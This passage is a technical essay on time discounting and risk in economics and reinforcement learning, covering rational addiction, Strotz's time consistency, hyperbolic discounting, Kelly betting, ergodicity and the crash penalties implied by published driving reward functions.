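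In *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2002) depart further from Becker and Murphy by proposing that processes such as attention affect behaviour independently of preferences. If that is right, taking a drug doesn't even show that the user preferred it at that moment.

### What can an "as if" model show about welfare?

Economists often defend unrealistic models by saying people behave as if they were solving the equations. Rogeberg (2004), in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously*, rejects this defence of the theory of rational addiction. He considers the theory's assumptions wildly inaccurate and its claims impossible to falsify with data. In a letter that Gelman (2009) published on his blog, Rogeberg says some economists find the theory "pretty silly".

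At least some of the theory's predictions can be falsified. If the mothers in Gruber and Koszegi's study had ignored announced taxes, that would have counted against the theory. The charge that nothing could falsify it is stronger when it concerns welfare. In a collection of three essays, also called *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously*, Rogeberg argues that there are theoretical and empirical reasons to think the model fails to reflect the welfare of real people.

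Rogeberg and Nordberg (2005) argue in *A defence of absurd theories in economics* that a theory with bizarre assumptions can be a convenient way to bundle facts, as long as economists use it only to work out what those facts imply. By this standard, economists could use the model to predict how much tax revenue a price rise will bring in, if it fits the data on smoking and prices, but not to conclude that smokers are better off smoking. That conclusion comes from the assumption that smokers maximise their own welfare, not from the data.

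In a postal survey of everyone with peer-reviewed work on rational addiction theory, 44 per cent of respondents reportedly thought the theory useful for predicting total consumption, while 56 per cent thought it offered relevant insights into welfare and public policy. Only 27 per cent took it as evidence that addictions really are a series of rational choices that maximise welfare, although the welfare conclusions depend on that claim.

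Suppose two people in the two-state example are dependent and use at every step. One has γ = 0.5 and is following the best plan for that discount factor, so a ban that forces this person to quit lowers the value of their future from 12 to 10. The other has γ = 0.9 and resolves every evening to quit, but gives in every morning. The same ban raises the value of this person's future from 60 to 90. Because their consumption records are identical, a regulator who has only those records cannot know which person the ban would help.

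## Would the agent regret it, and is it rational to prefer sooner to later?

A smoker may resolve every evening to quit and give in every morning. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked how this can happen to someone who has foreseen everything correctly. The person chooses the best plan for the whole future today and can choose again tomorrow. Their preferences are time-consistent if tomorrow's choice always matches the rest of today's plan.

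An agent can weight a reward by its calendar date or by how far away it is. Strotz might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, or because it is only a week away. Only the weight based on distance changes as the date approaches, and this change can lead him to abandon an earlier plan.

Write D(d) for the weight of a reward d steps away. Seen from today, rewards at steps 10 and 11 have weights D(10) and D(11), and seen from tomorrow they have weights D(9) and D(10). The trade-off between them stays the same only if

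D(11)/D(10) = D(10)/D(9)

The same must hold for every other pair of dates, so each step of delay must reduce the weight by the same proportion, which gives D(d) = γᵈ. Strotz proved that no other way of discounting by delay is time-consistent.

The discounted objective in reinforcement learning has this form, so an agent that maximises it never rejects its habit. In the earlier two-state example, a dependent agent gets 6 for using and 0 for quitting, and a healthy one gets 10 for abstaining. Quitting today instead of tomorrow means giving up 6 points now to gain 10 at the next step. At γ = 0.5 those 10 points are worth only 5 now, so the agent waits. When it considers quitting at any later date, it makes the same comparison with both sides multiplied by the same power of γ, so it never plans to quit and never does.

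An agent can keep to its plan and still wish it had started differently. In the earlier example, an agent with γ = 0.99 takes 1 point at every step, and each time it causes itself a harm of 100 that arrives 500 steps later. When the first harm arrives, the harms it has caused but not yet suffered have a discounted total of about 9,900, and it has already received the points it took in return. If it counts only what is still to come, it would much prefer that its earlier self had abstained, though it goes on acting in the same way.

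Strotz's formula avoids this kind of regret by keeping past dates in the sum. With a constant γ, past dates have weights greater than 1, so a pleasure from 500 steps ago has a weight of 0.99⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 152, and still outweighs today's harm of 100. Hardly anyone values old pleasures that highly. Time consistency therefore guarantees that the agent won't change its plan, but whether it regrets the plan depends on how it weighs the past.

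### Quitting tomorrow

According to Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, behavioural research has found overwhelmingly that people discount hyperbolically, with

D(d) = 1/(1 + kd)

where a larger k means more impatience. Most of the studies looked at single choices, so they are weaker evidence about how people behave over a long sequence of decisions.

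Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a standard example of the resulting change of mind. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. A k of 0.2 per day produces this reversal:

| When the person chooses | Value of $100 | Value of $110 one day later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the first payment | 14.3 | 15.3 |
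| 5 days before | 50 | 50 |
| On the day | 100 | 91.7 |

An exponential discounter prefers the $110 whenever γ is above about 0.909, however far away the payments are.

If the dependent agent has hyperbolic weights with k = 1, rewards now and at the next three steps are multiplied by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Quitting today instead of tomorrow still loses 6 and brings a gain worth 5, so the agent waits. Delaying from tomorrow to the day after would gain 6 × 1/2 = 3 and lose 10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3, so the best plan is to quit tomorrow. The next day the agent applies the same weights from its new position and waits again, so it goes on using forever. Yet it always ranks quitting at once above using forever, because even with these weights, six steps of better health are enough to outweigh the pain of quitting.

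Strotz describes two strategies for people who know they won't keep to their plans. One is precommitment, which means binding their future selves. Strotz himself chose to receive his annual salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the money by taking it earlier. The dependent agent would give up as much as 1 point today for a device that forced it to quit tomorrow, because it values quitting tomorrow 1 point more than quitting today.

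If an agent can't bind itself, its other strategy is to choose the best plan it will actually carry out. Lattimore and Hutter treat this as a game between the agent's selves at different ages. In the habit example, suppose the agent knows when it would next be willing to quit. If that is one, two or three steps away, waiting is better than quitting now. If it is four steps away, the discounted rewards up to that point are 12.8 for quitting now and 12.5 for waiting, so the agent quits. The agent will therefore keep to a plan of being ready to quit at every fourth step, which delays quitting by at most three steps. If it instead trusted its resolutions to quit later, the same discount function would lead it to continue the habit forever.

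### When the weights may change with age

Lattimore and Hutter also allow the discount function itself to change as the agent gets older. Write d(k,t) for the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at time t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each age k, there is a number αₖ such that

d(k,t) = αₖ × d(1,t) for every t from k onwards

A consistent agent may rescale all its remaining weights as it ages, but it may not change their proportions. If the weights depend only on delay, γᵈ is again the only option. If they depend on the date, they can have any shape. For example, an agent that gives no weight to rewards after step 1,000 is consistent.

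An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead is not time-consistent. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one always sees a larger reward one step away. It plans to collect that reward, but at the next step it decides to wait again, so it never collects anything. An agent with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step. Programs that play games often search to a fixed depth, but Lattimore and Hutter think this seldom does them serious harm, because most games don't reward this kind of waiting. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in γ, cause only small losses.

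By the same theorem, hyperbolic weights needn't lead to a reversal. Suppose someone's weights follow the curve 1/(1 + kd) because the payment may fall through and they don't know the rate of risk. After 30 days without a mishap, they have learned that the risk is probably low. The right weight for one more day of waiting is then D(31)/D(30), or about 0.97, rather than D(1), which is 0.83. On day 30, the $110 due a day later is therefore worth about $107, and the person waits as planned. Reversals come from restarting the curve each day, as if the person had learned nothing about the risk.

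### Work and play

A combination of two consistent objectives may be inconsistent. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, calls his example the Procrastinator's Peril. At every step the agent either works or plays. Playing brings 0.5, which it discounts at γ = 0.5, and working brings 0.3, which it discounts at γ = 0.9. It values a plan by adding up the two discounted sums:

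| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent values playing today at 0.5 and working today at 0.3. It values playing tomorrow at only 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.27, and the gap widens after that. So it decides to play today and work from tomorrow onwards. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and makes the same decision, so it ends up playing every day, which is the plan it ranked last.

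A designer could remove the inconsistency by adding the two rewards and discounting both at a single γ. Playing then gives a reward of 0.5 at every step and working gives 0.3, so the agent plays forever at every γ and no longer intends to stop. If the designer gives working the higher reward, the agent works forever. No choice of fixed rewards makes "play once, then work" the only optimal policy, because this MDP has one state and therefore has an optimal policy that takes the same action at every step.

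Pitis proves that the difficulty is general. He asks for a combined preference that meets these conditions:

- It follows the usual axioms of expected utility.
- It is time-consistent.
- It is indifferent between two prospects whenever every separate objective is.
- It works for any set of objectives that are themselves rational and time-consistent, and each objective makes some difference to it.

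No such preference exists in any environment that contains three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two. Under the first and third conditions, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If the first objective values two prospects equally and the second does not, only the second contributes to the difference in their combined value, so delaying both prospects by one step must shrink that difference by the second objective's discount factor, γ₂. Because the combined preference is time-consistent, the delay must also shrink the difference by the combined preference's own discount factor, which must therefore equal γ₂. The same argument with the objectives swapped shows that this factor must also equal γ₁, which is impossible unless γ₁ and γ₂ are equal.

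The remedy is to let the rewards depend on history. Pitis multiplies the weight of each objective by its own discount factor after every step. After one step, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9, so playing again is worth 0.25 and working is worth 0.27. These are the values the agent predicted, so it sticks to its plan. It needs to remember only one extra number per objective. The theorem does not determine which discount factor the combined agent should use, and Pitis regards that as a question of value.

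Under this solution, the agent's preferences at the first step govern all the later ones. After ten steps, play has less than a three-hundredth of the weight of work, so the agent will never play again, however much its later selves might wish to. Pitis doubts that anyone should be bound forever by old preferences, and proposes letting the influence of past weights fade. In one variant, the agent gradually comes to value playing once every ten steps. With slow fading, it plays once, works for 23 steps and then plays every tenth step. Judged by the agent's preferences at the first step, this is worth 3.163, compared with 3.200 for following the original plan exactly.

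### A dial that only goes up

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes someone who, unlike the procrastinator, can't rank his options even at a single moment. A device sends a current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting for $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one with the money. At setting 1,000 he would be in such pain that he would gladly give back the $10 million to return to 0. Quinn thinks most people are in a similar position, since they like to eat but also care about how they look.

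These preferences form a cycle. If a number V(n) measured how good each setting was, money included, it would have to satisfy

V(0) < V(1) < V(2) < … < V(1000) < V(0)

which is impossible. No rewards and no discount factor can therefore represent the self-torturer. An agent with a constant discount factor that keeps up a harmful habit prefers the whole course of action as well as each step, whereas the self-torturer prefers every step and rejects the whole.

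Suppose the pain at setting n of the dial is as bad as losing 20n² dollars. At setting 1,000, the pain is as bad as losing $20 million, twice the total payment. A maximiser would stop at 250, because the step from 249 to 250 adds $9,980 of pain, just under the $10,000 payment, and the next step adds $10,020. To work this out, it has to count increases in pain that it can't feel, whereas Quinn's puzzle depends on the claim that a reasonable person may ignore each of them.

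The usual advice to the self-torturer is to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that someone who turned the dial to 1,000 without ever making a plan has broken no resolution, yet has clearly gone wrong. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, whose answer White also discusses, say that the mistake lies in the whole pattern of choices, because a life without much pain is a vague goal that no single step ruins, although all the steps together do. White finds this incomplete. He argues that the self-torturer should be guided by the plans that it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted one. Someone offered a single choice between settings 250 and 251 may then take the higher one, while the self-torturer who has climbed to 250 may have good reason to stop. As with Pitis's remedy, the right action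 depends on more than the options available at the time.

### Is impatience a mistake?

A time-consistent agent may still be wrong to discount at all. Pure time preference, which means caring less about something only because it comes later, had a poor reputation among economists. Strotz quotes William Stanley Jevons, who held that "people of good sense" discount the future only because it is uncertain, and mentions Arthur Pigou's comparison of impatience to a defective telescope.

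In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) showed that impatience can follow from postulates that don't mention it. He considered someone who ranks plans of consumption over an endless future. His postulates include continuity (very similar plans have similar values), sensitivity (changing consumption in a single period can change a plan's value) and stationarity (if two plans have the same consumption in the first period, removing that period and moving the rest forward doesn't change which plan is better). Together with some further postulates, these imply impatience for at least some broad classes of plans.

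The reason is easiest to see if the value of a plan is a weighted sum. Stationarity makes each weight a fixed multiple β of the one before, and sensitivity rules out weights of zero. β must be less than 1 because undiscounted sums over an endless future can be infinite, which makes them impossible to compare.

Koopmans's theorem shows that a numerical ranking of endless futures must involve impatience if it has these properties, but someone who thinks impatience is irrational can reject one of the properties. The argument also has little force for one person's life, because weighting all times equally over eighty years gives every plan a finite total, and the plans can be compared without impatience.

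The economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that all periods should have equal weight. The philosophers Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls also held that when an experience happens is not in itself a reason to care less about it. Derek Parfit rejected discounting the interests of later generations merely because they come later, but he thought it might be reasonable for people to care less about their own distant future, because their later selves may share few of their present memories, aims and traits. This reason supports discounting according to how much a person changes rather than how much time passes.

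Strotz treats impatience as a taste. He suspects that most people are born with a steep preference for the present and learn to plan consistently from parents and social pressure. He replies to people who think it foolish to discount anything for being remote in time that a strict upbringing must have changed their tastes. This may explain why they hold the view, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. An injury hurts as much next year as it would today. Preferring to postpone it differs from liking tea, because the same person still has to suffer the injury later.

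A better defence of discounting is that nearly everyone gives some times more weight than others. At step 500, the agent regretted its habit because it gave its past pleasures no weight. If it is reasonable to care more about a future pain than about an equal pain already over, then when an experience happens can matter, and opponents of discounting need to explain why this unequal treatment is allowed and discounting is not. They could reply that only neglect of the future does damage, because nobody can act on the past.

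Time consistency is an uncertain guide to rationality too. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that a forward-looking person should care about their overall well-being in all future periods, and not just about the pleasure of each moment. Tomorrow's well-being already includes tomorrow's concern for the days after it. Suppose a person's well-being today is today's pleasure plus a times tomorrow's well-being, a² times the next day's, and so on. The weights on the pleasures themselves work out as

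1, a, 2a², 4a³, …

At a = 0.45 these weights are 1, 0.45, 0.405 and 0.365. The first day of delay reduces the weight by 55 per cent and each later day by 10 per cent, so this person will make plans and break them. Their discount factor would be constant only if tomorrow's well-being were the only future well-being they cared about directly, and later days mattered to them only because they matter to tomorrow's self.

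### Discounting other people

Someone who discounts their own future has at least enjoyed the early benefit. But if the steps in the delayed-harm example are years, the agent takes its point each year and other people suffer the harm five centuries later. Calling impatience a taste is a much weaker defence in that case, since a taste for one's own early pleasure doesn't normally justify injuring strangers. Strotz sees the same difficulty within a single life, and compares a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate, and each year the eldest dies and the next takes over.

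Chichilnisky (1997), in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, gives a precise sense in which discounting disregards later generations. She calls a way of ranking futures a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks one future above another, there is some date after which no changes to either or both futures would alter that ranking.

Every discounted sum is such a dictatorship. Let each generation's utility lie between 0 and 1. Everything from year N onwards then contributes at most γᴺ/(1−γ) to the total. If one future is ahead by ε, replacing both tails can't reverse the order once

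2γᴺ/(1−γ) < ε

Suppose γ is 0.99 a year and the first future is ahead by 1, the difference between the best and worst possible utility for a single year. Changing what happens from year 528 onwards then can't change the ranking, even if the first future now gives everyone the worst possible life from that year on and the second gives everyone the best. A γ closer to 1 makes that date later but doesn't remove it.

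Giving every generation equal weight instead of discounting is difficult. With N generations, each can have a weight of 1/N, but as N grows without limit, each weight shrinks to zero. Strotz adds that equal weights become meaningless when a limited stock has to last for infinitely many generations. Ranking futures by their long-run average utility ignores what happens to any finite number of generations. Chichilnisky calls this a dictatorship of the future, the opposite of the dictatorship of the present that discounting creates. She proves that some complete rankings avoid both. Pitis describes her approach as giving weight to both the early generations and the infinite average.

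Combining the discounted measure with the long-run average ranks the endless delayed-harm habit below abstaining, even if the average gets a weight of only 0.4 per cent. Continued forever, the habit is worth 0.34 per step on the discounted measure, if the discount weights are scaled to add up to 1, and −99 per step on the long-run average. But the mixture has no best plan, because stopping at any finite date brings the long-run average back to zero, and each extra act before that date still adds a little to the discounted part. Stopping after 101 acts is therefore better than stopping after 100, and stopping after 102 is better still. An agent that followed the mixture one step at a time would always have a reason to act once more.

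## Why would an expected-reward maximiser repeat a gamble that ends in ruin?

The delayed harms in the earlier examples were certain. When a harm is only possible, the expected return weights it by its probability. A small enough risk therefore barely lowers the expected return each time, and an agent may take it so many times that disaster becomes practically certain.

Suppose a safe action pays 0.9 at every step. A risky action pays 1, but each time there is a chance of 0.001 that everything ends and the agent gets nothing more. Let V be the value of taking the risk at every step. Then

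V = 1 + 0.999γV, which gives V = 1/(1 − 0.999γ)

| γ | Always safe | Always risky | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90 | 91.0 | Risky |
| 0.999 | 900 | 500 | Safe |

At γ = 0.99, the best policy takes the risk at every step, although the probability of ruin is 63 per cent within 1,000 steps and over 99.99 per cent within 10,000.

To find the largest risk p that the agent accepts, compare one risky step with none. The risky step earns an extra 0.1. With probability p it also costs the agent its safe future, which is worth 0.9/(1−γ) from the next step on. The risk pays if

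0.1 > pγ × 0.9/(1−γ), or p < (1−γ)/(9γ)

As in the earlier examples, a risk worth taking once is worth taking every time. The limit is one in 891 at γ = 0.99 and one in 8,991 at γ = 0.999. An agent at the limit lasts about nine effective horizons on average, whatever the value of γ. Raising γ makes the agent more careful, but at every γ below 1 there is some risk that it will keep taking, and any constant risk repeated forever ends in ruin with probability one. (If γ = 0.99 means that the process has a 1 per cent chance of stopping at each step anyway, the gamble is more sensible, because ruin comes first in only about 9 per cent of cases.)

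A designer can add an explicit penalty L for ruin. At γ = 0.99 the agent then stands to lose 90 + L instead of 90, and the limit becomes

p < 0.1 / (0.99 × (90 + L))

A penalty of just over 11 is enough to make the agent refuse the risk of one in 1,000. A penalty of 1,000 lowers the highest risk it will accept to about one in 10,800, but no finite penalty lowers this limit to zero. An infinite penalty would, but if every available action carried some risk, all of them would be worth minus infinity and the agent could not choose between them.

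### Double or nothing

Suppose a bet doubles the agent's money with probability 0.6 and otherwise takes all of it. Each round multiplies the expected amount by 1.2, so a dollar staked for 20 rounds grows to about $38 on average. The agent has about a 1 in 27,000 chance (0.6²⁰) of winning every round and ending with $1,048,576, and otherwise it ends with nothing.

If the money counts as reward only when the agent cashes it in, a plan to stop after n rounds is worth

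(1.2γ)ⁿ

One more bet is therefore always better when 1.2γ is above 1, which means γ above 0.83. An agent that follows this reasoning never cashes in, so its return is zero. There is no best policy, because every stopping point is worse than the next one. The theorem that guarantees a best policy covers only finite MDPs, and this agent's wealth has no upper limit. If the house closes the game at $1,048,576, the best policy is to bet everything 20 times and then cash in, and more than 99.99 per cent of the agents that follow it end up with nothing.

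Here a higher γ makes the agent keep betting, because the reward from cashing in later is discounted less. This is the opposite of the first example, where a higher γ made the agent play safe.

### Kelly's stake

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who gets tips over an unreliable wire and bets on them at even odds. Each tip is right with probability q. Staking everything maximises the gambler's expected capital, but Kelly observed that a gambler who kept this up indefinitely would go broke with probability one. He supposed instead that the gambler stakes a fixed fraction f each time. After W wins and L losses, each dollar has become

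(1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

Over many rounds the share of wins settles at q, so the logarithm of capital grows per round by

q log(1 + f) + (1 − q) log(1 − f)

This is largest at f = 2q − 1, which is 20 per cent when q is 0.6:

| Stake | Growth of expected capital per round | Long-run growth of a single gambler's capital per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
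| 50% | 10% | −3.3% |
| 100% | 20% | −100% |

Kelly showed that a gambler who stakes 20 per cent of their capital on each round of this gamble will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. Discounted expected reward is nevertheless higher for staking everything. At γ = 0.99, a plan to cash in after 20 rounds has a discounted expected value of 31 times the starting capital if the gambler stakes everything each round, and 1.8 times with Kelly's stake.

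Kelly used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, not because it measures how much the gambler values money. He said that a gambler whose wife let him bet one dollar a week, but not reinvest his winnings, should maximise his expected winnings. The winnings themselves then add up, and almost every such gambler will do well. Rewards in an MDP also add up, but that alone does not make it safe to maximise their expectation, because a gamble that can end the game can also remove all later rewards.

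People may adjust to this difference without being told to. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, participants' choices roughly fitted a logarithmic utility function when gambles multiplied their wealth, and a nearly linear one when gambles added to or subtracted from it.

### Samuelson's objections

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades against drawing too much from such long-run results. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (Samuelson, 1963), he describes offering his lunch companions a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would gladly take 100 such bets. He would come out ahead over 100 tosses if he called at least 34 correctly, which has a probability above 99 per cent.

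Samuelson called this a fallacy. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. After 99 tosses, he would refuse the last one. The 99th toss is then effectively the last, so he would refuse that too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier toss. The chance of losing money over 100 tosses is small, but he could lose as much as $10,000.

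The same reasoning works in reverse for an agent that cares only about expected money. It would accept the double-or-nothing bet at every level of wealth, so it should accept any number of such bets.

Samuelson's theorem depends on the strong condition that the colleague refuses the single toss at every level of wealth. Someone with logarithmic utility accepts it once they have more than $200. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long sequence might be worth accepting if single tosses became acceptable at higher incomes. Ross (1999) went further, arguing that accepting long series of good bets is both consistent with expected utility and quite common. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, revisits the case of people who become less averse to a given bet as they get richer.

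Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked to divide the risk by making 100 bets of $1 against $2. Likewise, when an insurance company insures more ships, each owner's risk falls because more owners share it, but the company's total risk does not.

*The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson, 1971) disputes the belief that maximising the growth rate of wealth, as Kelly's gambler does, comes close to maximising expected utility if the sequence of bets is long enough. The 60 per cent bet shows why this belief is wrong. A gambler whose utility is the square root of final wealth should stake 38 per cent in every round, however many there are, although a typical gambler's capital hardly grows at that stake. One whose utility is −1/wealth should stake only 10 per cent. Kelly's gambler will almost certainly end up richer than either, but the first prefers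 a larger stake because he cares more about rare fortunes, and the second prefers a smaller one because he cares more about rare disasters.

In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) defends Kelly betting but accepts that these points are correct in theory. He reports a simulation in which 1,000 gamblers each start with $1,000 and make 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14 per cent of the stake. With Kelly's stakes, the median gambler finished with about $17,000, and 166 had more than $100,000. But 130 made no profit, and the worst result was $18. Halving the stakes cut the number without a profit to 46 and raised the worst result to $145, but only one gambler passed $100,000.

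Caring about the long run doesn't determine how much to stake either. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes dividing the average logarithmic growth by its standard deviation. By this measure, the best stake for the same 60 per cent bet is zero.

### One agent or many

Reinforcement learning researchers have recently taken up the dispute under the name of ergodicity. A reward process is ergodic if the average reward over one endless run equals the average over many runs at a single moment. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, argue that when these averages differ, expected return is a poor objective for anyone who cares how an individual agent fares.

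In the main example, an agent invests a share of its wealth in a coin toss that gains 50 per cent on heads and loses 40 per cent on tails. Investing everything makes expected wealth grow by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical agent loses about 5 per cent a round. Ten simulated agents each started with 100, and all ended up close to zero. Agents trained with PPO, the algorithm used in the grid-world experiments, also lost money, but less. Kelly's method is to stake 25 per cent of wealth each round, which makes typical wealth grow by about 0.6 per cent a round.

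Baumann and colleagues also describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. It can take a direct route through a crowd in 10 steps or a safe route in 20. On each direct trip, there is a 1 per cent chance that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route earns 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

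This example proves less than the coin toss, because 89 and 80 are the expected points for a single trip. Summed over all future trips without discounting, the direct route yields about 8,900 points before the robot is destroyed, while the total for the safe route grows without limit. With discounting, if each trip's points count on arrival, the direct route has the higher return whenever γ is below about 0.9992 per time step. The robot is therefore another case of the risk threshold, and maximising its average reward over time would also make it take the safe route. Baumann and colleagues point out that average reward doesn't help in the coin toss, because it still takes an expectation first and so favours investing everything.

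They review three remedies:

- Learn a transformation of the accumulated return from data, and reward the agent for changes in the transformed return. For the coin toss, the logarithm does this job.
- Mix the discounted return with an estimate of the long-run growth rate, computed from a sliding window of recent rewards.
- Make the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode, so that it learns from the whole sequence of results.

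Agents trained in each of these ways did better at the coin toss than agents trained in the standard way. There is little evidence from other tasks. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), the first method only slightly improved performance at balancing a pole on a cart. On a simulated arm-reaching task, only the agent with the transformed return learned a successful policy. Baumann and colleagues say that researchers have tried all three remedies only in fairly simple environments, and that how discounting fits into this theory is still an open question.

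Expected return can be the right objective, even for double or nothing. Suppose an owner gives 100,000 agents a dollar each, lets them make independent double-or-nothing bets for 20 rounds, and pools what is left. On average, three or four agents survive and the pool is worth $3.8 million. The chance that every agent goes broke is under 3 per cent. Staking everything is a reasonable plan for this owner, much as Samuelson's ships are a reasonable risk for a large group of owners. An owner with a single agent and a single dollar has the same expected return per dollar but will almost certainly go broke.

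### What a concave reward can do

One reply is that the reward should build in caution by being concave in money, meaning that each extra dollar adds less reward than the one before. Suppose the double-or-nothing agent receives the square root of its wealth when it cashes in. Each further bet then multiplies its expected reward by 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85, so it cashes in at once. But the reward has to be concave enough. If it is wealth to the power of 0.8, each bet multiplies the expected reward by about 1.04, and at γ = 0.99 the agent still stakes everything.

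If the agent can choose its stake, a designer can set each round's reward to the change in the logarithm of the agent's wealth. The stake in one round then affects only that round's expected reward, so the agent stakes Kelly's 20 per cent of its wealth for every discount factor γ.

Under another objective, which Ziemba lists and Samuelson also studied, the agent draws on its wealth for consumption and maximises the discounted sum of a concave utility of that consumption. With logarithmic utility and the 60 per cent bet, the best policy is to consume a share 1 − γ of its wealth in every round and stake 20 per cent of the rest. This is the same fraction that Kelly's gambler stakes, but the agent's wealth typically grows only if γ is above 0.98. At γ = 0.95 it consumes 5 per cent a round and typically gets about 3 per cent poorer, so its spending gradually takes its wealth towards zero even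 though no single bet ruins it.

Concavity has less effect when the designer applies it to each reward before summing. In the first example of this section, taking the square root of every reward turns 0.9 into 0.95 and leaves 1 and 0 unchanged. This halves the extra reward for taking the risk, and at γ = 0.99 the largest risk the agent will accept falls from one in 891 to about one in 1,830. The agent would then refuse the original risk of one in 1,000 but still accept some smaller risks, as it would with a finite penalty.

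There is also a distinction that no such function can make. Suppose one coin toss decides whether the agent gets 1 at every step forever or 0 at every step forever. Alternatively, a new toss decides the reward at each step. For any function u, the expected reward at every step is

½u(1) + ½u(0)

in both cases, so the discounted sums are equal at every γ. Most people would think an even chance of permanent ruin much worse than an endless mixture of good and bad days. To make the agent agree, the designer would have to let the reward depend on what has happened before, or give up the expected sum.

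### How many crashes will a driving reward accept?

Designers of self-driving cars have to decide how heavily to penalise a crash. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) worked out what published reward functions imply about this. They reviewed 19 publications and studied ten in detail. For the nine that allowed it, they estimated the total reward for a trip that reaches its destination, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. They did not discount future reward, because they considered discounting in such tasks a training aid and not part of the goal.

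Seven of the nine reward functions give more reward for crashing halfway than for staying parked. In the reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, each metre of progress adds 1 point and total collision damage subtracts 0.00002 points, which the car regains by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

For the other two, Knox and colleagues looked for the share p of successful trips at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

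parked = p × success + (1 − p) × crash

At that point there are p/(1−p) successful trips for every crash. Adding the half trip that ends in the crash and multiplying by the length of a trip gives the distance per crash:

| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Success | Distance per crash at which driving equals parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | None: a certain crash beats parking |
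| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31 | 1.02 km |
| Crossing an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |

(For the crowd task, Knox and colleagues print −516 for the crash, which leaves out the penalty for speed. Their published distance matches the corrected figure.)

The intersection reward therefore favours driving over staying parked even if the car crashes once for every five or six successful crossings. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions favours driving if the car averages just over 1.02 km between crashes. That is about 2,000 times the crash rate Knox and colleagues estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, and they say it should not be judged by the standards of real roads.

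These distances depend on rough assumptions about speeds and routes, though most of the gaps are too large for that to matter. The figures show which option has the higher expected discounted reward when the only alternative to dangerous driving is not to drive. They don't predict how often a trained car would crash, because an agent that could avoid crashes by giving up a little reward would usually earn more overall by doing so.

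Discounting explains little of this. With γ = 0.99 per step, the distance for the intersection rises only from 0.11 to about 0.14 km, because the losses from waiting also lie in the future. The main problem is that the crash penalty is too small. For the CARLA reward to favour parking over driving that crashes more than once per 2,000 km, roughly the drunk teenager's rate, the penalty would have to be about two million points.

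Designers have a reason to avoid penalties of that size. A car that is still learning crashes often, so it may find that staying parked is its best option and never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. All eight designers who described their process to them had instead adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the complaint that research on autonomous driving pays too little attention to how rewards are designed.

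## Would a different discount factor remove the problem?

A designer who finds that an objective favours a harmful habit might first try changing γ, since it is a single number and the rewards can stay as they are. This works for some of the earlier examples. In one, an act brings 1 point now and a harm of 100 after 500 steps. The agent repeats the act forever at γ = 0.99, but abstains once γ⁵⁰⁰ × 100 exceeds 1, which happens when γ rises above about 0.9908.

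### Raising γ

By Blackwell's theorem, every finite MDP with fixed rewards has a policy that is optimal from every state for all γ between some critical value and 1. Such a policy, called Blackwell optimal, also has the highest average reward.

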